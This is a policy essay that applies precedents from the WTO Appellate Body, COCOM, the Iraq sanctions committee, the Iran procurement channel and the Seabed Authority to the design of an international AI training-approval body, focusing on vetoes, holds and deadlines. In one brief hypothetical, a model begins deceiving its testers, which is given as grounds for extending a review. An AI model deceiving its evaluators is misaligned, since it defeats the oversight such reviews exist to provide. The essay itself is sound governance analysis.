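The Appellate Body slowed down well before it stopped hearing appeals. When two seats were vacant, IP-Watch (2017) was already reporting fears of substantial delays, and from October 2018 the same three people had to hear every appeal. A rule that let judges finish their cases after their terms expired could ease the problem, but the United States objected to that as well, arguing that only the member governments could decide who was a judge.

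President Biden did not lift the block, and Trump has kept it in his second term. On November 24, 2026, Colombia proposed on behalf of 132 members that the selection process begin, and the United States refused for the 102nd time, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). Third World Network reported that a similar proposal in 2018 had about 67 sponsors. Support has almost doubled since then, but the decision requires consensus, so the United States can still block it alone.

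### Why reverse consensus did not protect appointments

Under the trade system that preceded the WTO, a government that lost a dispute could block the ruling by objecting to it. The WTO's founders reversed this rule for rulings when they set up the organization in 1995. Under reverse consensus, which American officials call "negative consensus", members adopt a panel report unless every one of them agrees to reject it. Adoption is practically automatic because the winner would have to agree to reject a ruling in its own favor.

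The same rule covers the creation of panels, though a government can object only once. On May 22, 2026, India blocked China's request for a panel on Indian tariffs and solar subsidies. This delayed the panel by a month, until China asked again on June 23 and got it (Kanth, 2026, *US again extends Appellate Body paralysis amid DSS reform talks*). The United States used its single objection in November against a Brazilian complaint about new American tariffs.

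The founders left appointments under ordinary consensus. Reverse consensus would have been awkward because members have to choose among candidates, whereas a panel report is a single text that they can accept or reject. A candidate would win unless every member objected, including the government that nominated them, so two rivals for the same seat would both win.

A majority vote would avoid that problem. The treaty that founded the WTO allows voting when consensus fails, and some legal scholars argue that members could lawfully fill the seats this way. Members have not tried it. Many governments value their own power to object and do not want to set a precedent for overriding it. They would also give up whatever leverage they have with Washington over reform.

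Blocking appointments was enough to defeat the protection for rulings too. Reverse consensus applies to a panel report only if nobody has appealed it. An appeal suspends the report until the Appellate Body rules, which used to take months. The Appellate Body now has no judges, so the suspension lasts indefinitely.

### Appeals to an empty tribunal

A government that loses before a panel can file an appeal that nobody can hear, which trade lawyers call "appealing into the void". WTO members then cannot adopt the panel's report, so the losing government has no binding duty to change its policy, and the winner cannot get permission to retaliate with trade barriers. The disputed measure usually stays in place.

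The United States appealed in October 2020, after a panel ruled against its tariffs on Chinese goods, while it was blocking the appointment of any judges to hear the appeal. American officials told the other members that the panel's report could not be adopted and that they would submit their arguments once there were judges to hear them, according to the statement republished by WITA, a Washington trade association.

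On February 24, 2026, the United States again appealed a ruling to the Appellate Body, on the same day that it blocked appointments to it for the 95th time, Kanth (2026) reported in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*. A panel had upheld China's complaint about tax credits that paid a bonus for using domestic materials under the Inflation Reduction Act, an American climate and industrial law. Naidu (2026) argues in *Into the Void* that governments demanding tighter rules on other countries' subsidies have shown that they can break the existing rules without meaningful consequence.

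*Developments Around the WTO Appellate Body*, from Japan's trade ministry (METI), counts 26 such appeals by the end of March 2025. The parties later settled two of them. Seven other cases were already pending when the Appellate Body stopped working, which left 31 disputes unresolved. At least two more have followed: the American appeal and a dispute between the European Union and Indonesia over steel duties, in which both sides appealed in November 2025.

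The EU's part in that case shows that governments that had not created the void used it too. The EU supports the monthly proposal to fill the seats and had repeatedly asked Indonesia to accept arbitration instead.

The possibility of such an appeal also affects disputes in which nobody has appealed. A panel ruled for Taiwan against Indian technology tariffs in April 2023. By April 2026, the two governments had asked nine times to postpone a decision on adopting the panel's report while they negotiated, according to *Brazil takes helm at DSB as US maintains Appellate Body blockage* (Kanth, 2026). If Taiwan pressed for adoption, India could block the ruling by appealing, so Taiwan has a reason to keep negotiating even though it won.

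METI's figures show how use of the system changed between the five years up to 2019 and the five years after:

| | 2015–2019 | 2020–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| New disputes | 105 | 38 |
| Disputes that went to a panel | 77 | 27 |
| Disputes in which members adopted a panel report | 44 | 13 |
| Disputes settled or dropped | 11 | 20 |

Robert Howse, a trade law professor at New York University, thinks people have exaggerated the damage. In *Unappealable but not Unappealing* (2023), he pointed out that members were still bringing "a steady stream" of disputes and that panels were still following the Appellate Body's old rulings. He also noted that some governments had ignored adverse rulings for years while the Appellate Body was working. Europe did so in disputes over bananas and hormone-treated beef, even though the winners retaliated.

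He is right that the system survived, but members brought far fewer disputes, about eight a year from 2020 to 2024 compared with 21 a year before that. There were 13 in 2025, according to MLex's *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says* (2026). The pandemic and the general turn toward unilateral tariffs probably contributed to the fall, along with the empty tribunal.

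### The American case and the replies to it

American officials say the Appellate Body broke its own rules first, and their central complaint is overreach. The dispute treaty forbids judges to "add to or diminish" the rights and obligations that governments agreed to, and the United States says they did so repeatedly. In *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026), the US trade representative's office called this limit vital to American sovereignty because it keeps the country from being bound by rules Congress has not approved. In October 2026 the United States listed 56 examples of overreach from 2000 to 2019.

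One of the longest disputes was over "zeroing", a way of calculating whether a foreign company is dumping, or selling abroad for less than it charges at home. Suppose a company charges $100 at home and makes two sales in America, one at $90 and one at $110. On average it isn't dumping. American officials counted the $10 shortfall on the first sale but treated the $10 excess on the second as zero, so they found dumping and could charge a higher duty. The Appellate Body ruled against the practice. The United States argued that the judges had invented a prohibition that was not in the treaty text.

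Another quarrel was about China. Governments may impose duties to offset subsidies from a foreign "public body". According to the Japan Economic Foundation, the Appellate Body held that majority state ownership alone did not make a company a public body. American officials say such rulings favor economies in which the state directs much of industry.

They also complained about procedure, saying that the judges often missed the treaty's 90-day deadline for deciding appeals, gave opinions on questions they did not need to settle, and reviewed the meaning of countries' domestic laws. The United States has also objected to judges departing from the treaty text and then treating their own interpretations as precedent, a concern it repeated in USTR's *U.S. Statements at the July 25, 2025, DSB Meeting* (2025).

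Some of these complaints appear to have merit. The treaty sets a 90-day limit, and the Appellate Body exceeded it. But blocking appointments in response left seats empty, which made the deadline even harder to meet.

Other members offered to fix much of this. In 2019 David Walker, New Zealand's ambassador, drafted a decision that would have restated the deadline, limited the scope of appeals and denied that past rulings were binding precedent. A large majority supported it. The United States rejected it because members had not discussed why the judges had departed from the rules. This objection had some merit, since judges who had ignored a deadline once could ignore a restatement of it, but it also set a condition that no draft could easily meet.

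Colombia, speaking for the members that want the seats filled, replies that governments have a duty to fill them and that talks about reform do not suspend that duty. If the tribunal exceeded its powers, the members could have corrected its interpretations through the WTO's political bodies. But that would have required broad agreement, which the United States was unlikely to get on subjects like zeroing.

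It is hard to say how far the United States is blocking appointments on principle. Administrations of both parties have made similar complaints about the Appellate Body since before 2016, which suggests that American officials believe them. But the United States has also benefited from the empty tribunal whenever it lost a case, and its 2026 appeal is difficult to explain as a defense of proper procedure. Since principle and self-interest have both favored the block for years, other governments cannot tell which the United States would choose if the two conflicted.

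An AI approval body would produce similar grievances. Its reviewers would have to apply phrases such as "unacceptable risk" to models that the treaty's drafters never imagined, and a government that lost could plausibly say the reviewers had made up new rules. The United States, not China, stopped the Appellate Body from working, which complicates the usual American worry that rivals will use international bodies as weapons.

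### The appeal arrangement that other members built

In April 2020 the European Union and a group of other members set up a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). It uses an article of the dispute treaty that lets two governments send a dispute to arbitration if both agree. Participants promise in advance to use arbitrators for appeals against each other, and not to appeal to the Appellate Body while it can't hear cases. They sign a separate arbitration agreement for each case. The United States couldn't block the arrangement because the participants didn't need anyone else's permission.

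They also tried to meet the American complaints. Arbitrators may address only questions necessary to resolve the dispute, and the rules let them drop some claims to finish within 90 days, according to Gao, a trade law scholar. Howse thinks the arbitrators in the first case, about Colombian duties on European frozen fries, came closer than the Appellate Body had to giving national authorities the deference the treaty requires. Washington has remained skeptical and sometimes hostile, which suggests that it objects to more than procedure.

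In March 2026, thirty-four participants, including China, Japan, Britain and Brazil, signed the WTO joint statement *Supporting the Rules-Based Multilateral Trading System* (2026). Barbados, Liechtenstein and Moldova had joined that month. Counting the EU's member states separately brings the total to 61, up from 54 a year earlier.

The arrangement has produced few rulings. By mid-2026 governments had agreed to use it or its procedures in 15 disputes, and arbitrators had issued three awards, one of them in a case involving Turkey, which is not a participant. Its main effect may be on cases that never reach an appeal. The Japan Economic Foundation credits it with China's quick withdrawal of measures in a patent dispute, and thinks it helped China and Canada to settle several disputes in January 2026, because neither could block a ruling by appealing to an Appellate Body that has no members.

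Its weakness is that joining is voluntary. The United States, India and Indonesia have not joined, so it doesn't help a country that wins a case against one of them unless that government agrees to arbitrate the dispute. Governments occasionally do agree to this. In June 2026, the EU and Indonesia agreed that either could seek appeal arbitration over compliance in a palm oil case, according to EEAS's *EU Statements at the Regular Dispute Settlement Meeting, 23 June 2026* (2026).

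Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025), in *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, expect the Appellate Body to remain out of action for years and hope that the MPIA will eventually include all WTO members. Van den Bossche held the Appellate Body seat that has been empty since December 2017. The two also warn that many of the reforms under discussion would weaken appeals, so a deal that satisfied the United States might not restore what other members lost.

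### Reform talks in late 2026

In June 2022 all WTO members, including the United States, committed to discussions aimed at having a fully working dispute system by 2024. Marco Molina, a Guatemalan diplomat, led informal talks that produced a text of more than 40 pages, but its section on appeals contained only the words "Work in Progress". Formal talks followed in 2024, and after about 170 hours negotiators had provisional drafts on narrower points, such as limiting appeals over facts to egregious errors. They still disagreed on whether to have a permanent tribunal and whether a losing government should have an automatic right to appeal.

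They missed the deadline, and Trade β Blog's *WTO reform talks from 2022* (2026) found no reported movement on dispute settlement since December 2024. A new chair, Brazil's ambassador, restarted discussions in June 2026. By September members had agreed that they needed to relearn the system's history. In October the United States objected to the chair summarizing members' comments, according to Trade β Blog's *Talks rich in ideas, but poor (so far) in prospects of agreement* (2026).

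American officials now question whether the system can be reformed at all. The block therefore looks less like a bargaining position, because there may be no concession that would end it.

One subject of the October session was making panel reports final. If governments could no longer appeal, reverse consensus would apply to every ruling, and the empty seats on the Appellate Body would no longer matter. Members would give up the chance to correct a bad ruling in exchange for a system that no single government could stall.

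### What empty seats would do to an AI approval body

A government could disable an AI approval body in this way only if the body's seats expired, the body needed a minimum number of members to act, and new appointments required that government's consent. The government could then withhold its consent until too few members remained.

How quickly blocked appointments would stop an AI body depends on the length and spacing of its reviewers' terms. Suppose the body has seven reviewers with evenly spaced four-year terms and needs three of them to approve a training run. One term ends about every seven months, so the body stops working when the fifth seat falls vacant, about 34 months after the block begins. With two-year terms, it would take about 17 months. If all the terms ended on the same day, a single refusal to appoint replacements would close the body that day.

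The MIRI draft treaty would also let either the United States or China block an appointment, by rejecting every candidate for head of the technical staff. Either country could stop all medium-sized training runs at once by not sending its inspectors. At the IAEA, by contrast, no single country can keep the Director General's post empty.

What a vacancy does then depends on the default outcome, which may differ for each of the body's tasks:

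| Task of the empty body | If nobody can decide | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Hear WTO appeals | The ruling never takes effect | The government that lost |
| Approve training runs | No run can start | Anyone who wants training to stop, or is training in secret |
| Order pauses during training | Runs continue | Developers with runs under way |
| Hear appeals against refusals | Refusals stand | The members that refused |

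Trade continues while the WTO's Appellate Body is empty, but an AI body with empty seats would hold up even projects that everyone considered safe. Blocking appointments would therefore disrupt AI training much more than it disrupts trade. It would also stop allies' applications along with rivals', whereas a hostile reviewer could refuse only the rivals'. As with retaliatory vetoes, the harm would fall mainly on governments with large training plans of their own.

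A government might gain more by threatening to block an appointment than by blocking it. Everyone knows in advance when a reviewer's term will end, so a government could prepare its demands for that date. China could ask for looser controls on AI chips in return for its consent, or the United States could ask for a higher compute threshold. The pressure to give in came mostly from countries with a dispute to win at the WTO, but at an AI body it would come from every company with a pending application and would grow each month.

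A treaty could let reviewers stay until members agreed on successors, or let an outside authority appoint someone if members could not agree. Letting reviewers stay would keep the body operating, but a government that liked the present reviewers could keep them for years by rejecting every replacement. Those reviewers would then have a reason to favor that government.

Members of an AI body would also find it harder to build a substitute like the MPIA. A trade dispute mostly affects the governments involved, so they can settle it between themselves. If two governments approved each other's training runs while the official body's seats were empty, any danger from the models would affect everyone else too. The country that had blocked the appointments could then accuse them, perhaps correctly, of breaking the treaty.

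## Delay: how approval committees have stalled applications

A government can slow a rival's training run by asking for more time to study the application, without voting against it or keeping the reviewers' seats empty. An applicant that is refused can appeal or compare its treatment with that of others, but while a member is still studying the application, there is no decision to challenge. If the developer must wait for a decision before it can proceed, it is no better off than if the body had refused.

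### Ways to stall without refusing

The simplest method is a hold, in which a member suspends an application without formally rejecting it. The member may have to give a reason, but if the model hasn't been trained yet, the member can nearly always say that it needs more information.

Requests for data delay an application most when they come one at a time. If a reviewer sends five questions together and the developer needs 30 days to answer each, the developer can work on all five at once and finish in 30 days. If the reviewer waits for each answer before asking the next question, the process takes 150 days. A conscientious reviewer might also ask one at a time, since a good answer often raises a new question.

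Applicants cause some of the delay. GAO's *Export Controls* (1979), from the audit office of the US Congress, examined how the United States handled requests in COCOM, the Western export-control group. American officials said that five requests they had held for more than 90 days had arrived with too little data. The governments that had submitted them took between 85 and 266 days to supply the missing data.

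Members can also delay an application by arguing about definitions. The National Academies' *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System* reports that COCOM members often disagreed about a product's technical characteristics, and therefore about whether its sale needed the committee's consent. Members of an AI body could argue about whether computing used to generate training data counts toward a run's total FLOP, or whether further training of an old model is a new run. A developer just below the compute threshold might wait months for an answer.

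In a late referral, a member passes the application to another office or group of experts shortly before its answer is due. When American agencies disagreed about a COCOM request in the 1970s, they could appeal to deputy assistant secretaries and then to assistant secretaries while the other governments waited. Those referrals were probably genuine, but a member that wanted a delay could announce in the last week that its intelligence service needed to review the file.

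### What a delay does to a developer's lead

If a developer leads by L months and waits d months while its rivals continue, its lead falls to L − d. Two 90-day holds in a row would erase practically all of a six-month lead. If the rivals also have to wait r months, the lead becomes L − d + r. Equal delays cancel out, so a body that held everyone for 90 days would leave the order unchanged.

This arithmetic holds only if the developer makes no progress while it waits. But it could prepare better data or test new methods on small models, so a 90-day hold might set it back less than 90 days.

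Chinese AI models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and the gap has ranged from four months to fourteen. These figures are based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines measures of a model's abilities into a single score. The most recent estimate, in Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (November 27, 2026), puts the possible gap at up to nine months. Ahmed cites export controls, China's still-maturing chip technology and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on another model's output.

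Laboratories release new models only every few weeks or months, so two models rarely have the same score, and analysts have to choose how to convert scores into time. Suppose a Chinese model released in October scores 150, and American models scored 148 in March and 153 in June. The gap is seven months counting from the March model and four counting from the June model. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers to fit smooth lines to each country's results and compare the lines. In this example, a straight line between the two American models would give a gap of just under six months.

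The gap appears much smaller in other estimates, which compare scores directly. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 percent in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published by the state-run China Daily, put it at about 3 percent. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called the gap "effectively closed" and found that the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026). On Epoch AI's index, however, American models have led throughout.

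A small percentage gap can take months to close. If one model answers 96 questions in 100 correctly and another answers 93, their scores differ by about 3 percent, but the second makes almost twice as many mistakes. Estimates of the gap in months are more useful for judging a hold, but they compare released models and so leave out any lead a laboratory has with unreleased ones.

Two 90-day holds would cut a developer's seven-month lead to about one month, and would leave a developer with a four-month lead two months behind. A single hold would put a Chinese developer that was already seven months behind ten months behind, so a country trying to catch up also has reason to fear delay.

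A uniform rule might delay some developers more than others. Bloomberg Intelligence says American laboratories use large amounts of computing power to get the best performance, while Chinese firms work more efficiently and may give up some performance. If only the larger American training runs exceeded the compute threshold, Chinese developers could continue without applying. A leading developer's rivals could also learn from its last released model while its next one waited for approval.

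### Holds in the Iraq sanctions committee

The closest precedents for licensing individual training runs are international bodies that approved individual transactions. One was the UN committee that controlled trade with Iraq. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the Security Council banned nearly all trade with Iraq. Starting in December 1996, the oil-for-food program let Iraq sell oil under UN supervision and spend the money on food, medicine and other civilian goods.

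A sanctions committee made up of the Council's members reviewed the purchases. It worked by consensus, so any member could put a contract on hold. In November 1999, 389 contracts worth $1.04 billion were on hold, according to UN lists described by Global Policy Forum. The United States had placed 337 of the holds on its own, Britain had placed 29 on its own, and the two had placed 23 together. No other member was holding a contract.

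By May 2001 the total had reached $3.7 billion, according to UN News' *Iraq*. In one week the committee released 24 contracts worth $42 million and put another 24, worth $238 million, on hold. One electricity contract accounted for $147 million of the amount put on hold that week. The total had grown to about $5 billion by the time the Council changed the procedure in May 2002.

Members usually said that a contract lacked technical specifications or that the goods might have military as well as civilian uses. The goods held that week included diesel locomotives and FM radio equipment. The concern had some basis, since an army can use both, but a ministry repairing a country's railways would order the same things.

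The *Letter dated 24 June 2001 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq* (2001) accused the United States and Britain of obstructing humanitarian goods "on the flimsiest of grounds and pretexts". Other critics thought the United States wanted to keep the sanctions indefinitely to weaken Saddam Hussein, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002), which advises the US Congress. American officials answered that sanctions were essential to stop Iraq from rebuilding its banned weapons programs.

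Either motive could have led to the same hold. American policy was openly hostile to Saddam Hussein, so officials had little reason to release a doubtful contract quickly. After the 2003 invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles of banned weapons. This suggests that Washington had overestimated the danger, but it does not show that the holds were a pretext, because import controls may have helped prevent Iraq from rearming. The evidence is stronger for a political motive than for a commercial one, since holding a contract did not give the order to an American company.

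Other members used delay for their own purposes. Iraq was secretly collecting surcharges from companies that bought its oil, and the United States and Britain wanted the committee to stop this. At a hearing published as *The United Nations Oil-for-Food Program* (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, 2005), Representative Joe Barton said other members responded by demanding more proof or more time. The hearing's chairman, Ed Whitfield, blamed governments whose companies were profiting. But Representative Bart Stupak pointed out that the United States had refused to stop its allies from smuggling Iraqi oil. When the United States wanted to write to Syria about a reopened pipeline, other members refused, noting that the United States would not even discuss Iraq's illegal trade with Jordan and Turkey.

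The United States itself proposed the change that reduced the holds, after several of Iraq's neighbors had relaxed enforcement of the sanctions or begun openly defying them. It offered to ease the restrictions on civilian goods in return for more help keeping weapons technology out of Iraq, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003). The Security Council adopted the part of the plan that dealt with civilian exports in Resolution 1409 on May 14, 2002.

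Under the new procedure, UN experts checked each contract against a goods review list of items that might have military uses. Only contracts with listed items needed the committee's approval, so members could no longer hold orders for ordinary civilian goods. Those orders were delayed only while the experts checked them. The procedure was in place for less than a year before the invasion, too short a time to show whether members would have shifted their obstruction to disputes about the list.

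An AI treaty could use a list like the Iraq one, with reviewers examining only training runs that used methods known to be risky. The MIRI draft treaty does the reverse and lists approved methods. The Iraq list made trade faster because experts already knew which goods could help make weapons. But dangerous training methods may be new, and a list of known risks would miss them.

### COCOM and the charge of commercial motives

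COCOM, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, restricted Western sales of strategic technology to communist countries from 1950. By the late 1970s its fifteen members were Japan and every NATO country except Iceland. They kept a common list of items that their companies needed special permission to sell to communist countries. A government that wanted to allow a sale asked the other members for an exception. Delegates met weekly in Paris to consider these requests, and every member had to agree before one was approved.

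The US Office of Technology Assessment (1979), in *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, gives the results for four years:

| Year | Requests | Approved | Refused | Withdrawn | Pending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1,380 | 1,243 | 12 | 16 | 109 |
| 1975 | 1,798 | 1,646 | 22 | 36 | 94 |
| 1976 | 1,057 | 884 | 36 | 36 | 101 |
| 1977 | 1,087 | 836 | 31 | 44 | 176 |

Refusals were rare, but by 1977 there were almost six pending requests for every refusal. The United States had objected to 30 of the 31 requests refused that year. Over the four years, the committee refused 101 of about 3,080 requests from other members and none of about 2,240 from the United States.

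The difference could have arisen without favoritism. The United States had the strictest standards in the group, and American exporters had to satisfy their own government before it sent a request to Paris. The other members seldom objected to anyone's sales, so a request that had passed the American review was unlikely to fail.

Approval committees have a worse record on delay. Under COCOM's rules, members had 18 days to decide on a proposed sale, then an automatic two-week extension. The requesting government could then allow further extensions a week at a time. Missing a deadline did not count as approval. In the first half of 1977, the United States decided 41 of 202 requests by the first deadline and another 31 within the two-week extension, leaving 130 undecided.

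GAO also studied 76 requests that COCOM resolved in late 1977. In the cases with usable records that needed no separate American licence, the United States delayed its decision by an average of 36 days. Every other member's average delay was less than one day. Another 28 requests included American parts or technology, so the seller also needed an American licence to re-export them. Those took an average of 189 days to resolve, compared with 57 days for the rest.

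Officials and business people in allied countries suspected that Washington was holding up their sales to help American companies. A French spokesman described the attitude in COCOM as "prevent you from selling it until I acquire the product too". People often cited a $600 million nuclear power plant that a West German company planned to build in Soviet Kaliningrad. The United States and Britain objected in January 1975 because the Soviet Union did not accept international inspection of its nuclear plants. The Germans abandoned the project a year later, officially because of a dispute over supplying electricity to West Berlin. Some observers suspected that Washington wanted to protect Westinghouse, an American competitor that was reportedly interested in the deal. But a ban on such sales would also have made it harder for Westinghouse to sell reactors to the Soviet Union.

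Other evidence counts against a commercial plan. COCOM review added an average of 40 days to most American export cases, so the delays hurt American companies too. Foreign manufacturers began replacing American components to avoid the extra licence, so American suppliers lost business. In 1978 President Jimmy Carter refused to let Sperry-Univac sell a computer to the Soviet news agency TASS, and a French company eventually got the contract.

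In the 1980s a panel of the National Academies found widespread suspicion of self-interest. It looked for evidence of unfair American use of the exceptions process, especially on visits to Europe and Asia, and found none. The panel was American and was investigating a secretive organization, so it could have missed something. Still, foreign officials and companies had strong reason to give it any good examples they had.

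Bureaucracy better explains most of the delay. Several American agencies had to agree on each answer, and some of the officials involved did not know that COCOM had deadlines. When the State Department asked its delegates in Paris to recommend decisions themselves, their advice matched the agencies' final position in 25 of 27 cases, so the full review had changed very little. American officials also saw their country as "the conscience of COCOM" and believed that other members left the careful checking to them.

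An approval body for AI could have the same problem. The member with the most expertise might take the longest to review each application because it did the most work. Its rivals would see only the delay and would have little reason to assume good faith, since even American allies did not.

The US State Department found that certain computer cases moved faster after the Defense Department let the Commerce Department decide them alone. A similar arrangement for four other product lines had little effect because few requests involved those products.

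The National Academies' *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls* describes how COCOM later sorted exports into several levels of sensitivity. The most sensitive sales still needed unanimous approval, with eight weeks for questions. For some products, members had 45 days to decide on the whole category and could ask questions only in the first 30. Governments could allow the least sensitive sales without asking anyone. At the end of 1985, COCOM moved some equipment in 27 categories to this lowest level for sales to China, which removed the committee's delay for those sales.

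The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) proposed going further by making the list of controlled goods much shorter and normally approving requests for the goods still on it, provided that buyers accepted conditions inspectors could verify. Such a system would work less well for frontier training runs. COCOM could speed up because most requests were for fairly routine goods, whereas an AI body would review only the few runs its members considered most dangerous.

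### The Iran deal's procurement channel

The 2015 Iran nuclear deal created a faster procedure for approving sales of nuclear and dual-use goods to Iran. An exporting country submitted a proposal to a working group of the deal's parties, including the United States, Russia and China. According to the European External Action Service's *Information on the Procurement Channel* (2016), the group reviewed each proposal and sent a recommendation to the Security Council, which made the final decision. The group normally met every three weeks, and Iran had to certify how it would use the goods.

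The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)*, which has the Iran nuclear deal attached, set the deadlines. Each party to the deal had 20 working days to respond to an application and could ask for 10 more. If nobody had disapproved by then, the deal's Procurement Working Group recommended approval. If someone had, two parties could send the case to the deal's Joint Commission, which had another 10 working days to approve it by consensus. A recommendation to approve took effect unless the Council passed a resolution rejecting it within five working days.

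A party could still block a sale, but it had to object openly by a fixed date. In COCOM, by contrast, a member could stop a sale for months just by not answering.

By July 14, 2017, eighteen months after the Iran nuclear deal's procurement channel opened, countries had submitted 18 proposals. The channel had approved 12 and refused none, exporters had withdrawn three, and three were still pending, according to a UN Security Council (2017) presentation. That rate of about twelve proposals a year is within the range Belfield estimates for frontier training runs, which is five to twenty a year. The goods were often much less sensitive than a frontier model. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Status of the Iran Nuclear Deal's Procurement Channel* notes that two proposals in early 2017 were for goods that would only be displayed temporarily at an exhibition.

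Later reports for shorter periods also contain no refusals. The working group had recommended eight of the 13 proposals in one report (UN Security Council, 2018), while exporters had withdrawn two and three were under review. It had recommended one of the three proposals in another (UN Security Council, 2020), while the exporter had withdrawn one and one was under review.

Some exporters may have withdrawn because they expected an objection and wanted to avoid a formal rejection, while others may simply have lost the customer. The group's work was confidential, so outsiders could not examine the members' reasons. The parties had a clear security reason to check sales that might help Iran build a bomb, and there is no public evidence that any of them used the reviews to help its own exporters.

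The time saved by the deadlines is hard to estimate because earlier UN sanctions had banned most of these sales, leaving no similar review for comparison. The deadlines did little to increase trade. After the United States left the deal and restored its own sanctions, companies had reason to avoid Iran even if the channel would have approved their sales. All three proposals in the 2020 report came from one country. The UN Security Council (2025) later reported only that the channel "remained ready" to receive proposals.

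When a rule adopts proposals unless someone objects, a single member can still block them. In 2019 the Council official overseeing the resolution circulated some proposed updates under such a rule, and they failed because one member objected, according to the UN Security Council (2019). The channel's rule for sales gave proposals more protection at the final stage, because stopping a recommendation took a Council resolution rather than one member's objection.

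Even this procedure could be slow by the standards of AI. A disputed proposal could take 50 working days, or about ten weeks, including the five days the parties have to request a referral. A developer with a seven-month lead would lose a third of it in that time if its rivals did not have to wait.

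## Deadlines, automatic approval and the right to proceed

COCOM members could miss their deadlines without consequence, so a request could wait for months. An AI treaty could instead let training begin once the deadline passed. It could also let a government cite national security to overrule a refusal, or leave the agreement. Any of these provisions would weaken a rival's power to block training, but would also make it harder to stop a dangerous run.

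### A clock that questions cannot restart

Suppose a body has 60 days to review a training run. On day 50 a member asks a question, and the developer takes ten days to answer. If the clock keeps running, the review still ends on day 60. If the clock stops until the answer arrives, the review ends on day 70. If the answer starts a new 60-day review, the review ends on day 120, and the member can ask another question on day 110. Three such questions would stretch the review to 240 days, which is longer than the average lead of American models over Chinese ones.

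A treaty could close this loophole with a fixed sequence of steps. The technical staff first check the application against a published list of required documents, and the 60-day clock starts when they certify that nothing is missing. Members then have perhaps 20 days to send all their questions together. The clock pauses while the developer prepares its answers, but later questions do not pause it. If the body has not decided when the 60 days run out, the default outcome applies.

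The time a developer takes to answer reviewers' requests should not count toward the 60 days. Otherwise, a company expecting awkward findings could withhold its most important records until day 55. The treaty could also allow one extension of fixed length for new evidence, in case a reviewer learns on day 58 that a similar model has begun deceiving its testers. The Iran deal's procurement channel similarly let a party add ten working days to the first twenty.

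### Why automatic approval needs a reversed vote

Under automatic approval, an application counts as approved if the body has not decided by the deadline. This prevents members from blocking an application by stalling, but they can still vote it down. On a 35-member board that needs 24 votes to approve a run, twelve opponents could call a vote on the last day and defeat the application.

A reversed vote deals with those opponents, because they would need 24 votes to stop the run. But if a run could not start without a decision, they could block it by preventing the board from voting. An applicant therefore needs both a reversed vote and the right to proceed if the board misses its deadline. The WTO combines these rules in an extreme form for panel rulings, where one supporter is enough to save a ruling, but the combination did not cover appointments.

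The International Seabed Authority has both rules too, and governments adopted them largely to reassure countries that feared a hostile majority.

### The American objections of 1982

The Authority controls mining on the ocean floor beyond any country's jurisdiction. Companies hope to collect nodules there containing nickel, cobalt and other metals. A company needs a government sponsor and the Authority's approval of a "plan of work", first to explore an area and later to mine it.

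The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea set up this system. A conference adopted the convention on April 30, 1982, by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States voted against it, and in July President Ronald Reagan announced that the country would not sign. His statement, published by the Reagan Library (1982), noted that the countries voting no or abstaining produced more than 60 percent of the world's gross national product.

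Reagan accepted most of the Convention, including its rules on navigation, but objected to the mining system. He said the decision-making process would not give the United States a role that "fairly reflects and protects" its interests, and that qualified miners had no assured access to the seabed. Amendments could bind the United States without its approval. He also objected to rules that would discourage mining, the compulsory transfer of private technology, and the possibility that national liberation movements would share in the benefits.

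Much of this resembles the fear about an AI body. A company could meet every requirement and still be refused by countries with no mining industry of their own. Aarne and Petrie warn that a hostile majority might make a leading AI developer share its technology, which is close to Reagan's objection about technology transfer.

Other industrialized countries had similar difficulties with the Convention. By July 1994, 61 countries, almost all of them developing, had ratified it, according to the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission to the Council* (1994). The Convention was due to take effect that November, so the Authority would have opened without most of the countries that were able to mine.

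### The voting rules of 1994

According to the United Nations, the Secretary-General had started informal talks in 1990 to deal with these objections. The talks led to the UN General Assembly's *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994), which rewrote the mining system. The agreement ended the compulsory transfer of technology and dropped the review conference that could have imposed amendments on unwilling countries.

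It also changed how the Authority's governing board, a Council of 36 members, makes decisions. For voting, most of the members belong to one of four groups, called chambers:

- Four countries that consume or import large amounts of the minerals found on the seabed.
- Four of the eight countries that have invested most in seabed mining.
- Four major exporters of the same minerals.
- The developing countries that hold the Council's other seats.

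The chamber of consumers reserves a seat for the country that had the world's largest economy when the Convention took effect, which was the United States. The United States can claim the seat if it ratifies, as UNCLOS Debate's *U.S. Accession to the Law of the Sea Convention* explains.

An application goes first to the Legal and Technical Commission, a group of experts that decides by majority vote. If the Commission recommends approval, the Council must approve the plan unless two-thirds of the members voting, including a majority in every chamber, reject it. If the Council has not decided within a set period, normally 60 days, the plan counts as approved.

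The Council can still approve a plan that the Commission opposed or made no recommendation on, but then the usual voting rule applies. Approval takes two-thirds of the members voting, and a majority in any one chamber can block it.

| If all 36 members vote | Commission recommends approval | Commission does not recommend approval |
|---|---|---|
| What the Council needs | 24 votes to reject, with a majority in every chamber | 24 votes to approve, with no chamber's majority opposed |
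| Fewest members who can decide the outcome | 2 in a four-member chamber can save the plan | 3 in a four-member chamber can stop the plan |
| If the Council does not decide | Plan is approved | Plan is not approved |

These rules strongly protect an applicant once it has a recommendation. Two supporters in a four-member chamber could save its plan even if the other 34 members voted to reject it. If the United States joined, it would need only one ally among the large consumers. An AI treaty could give the countries with the most computing power their own chamber, which would protect American and Chinese developers in the same way. It would also let the two countries save each other's dangerous runs if the technical staff had wrongly recommended them.

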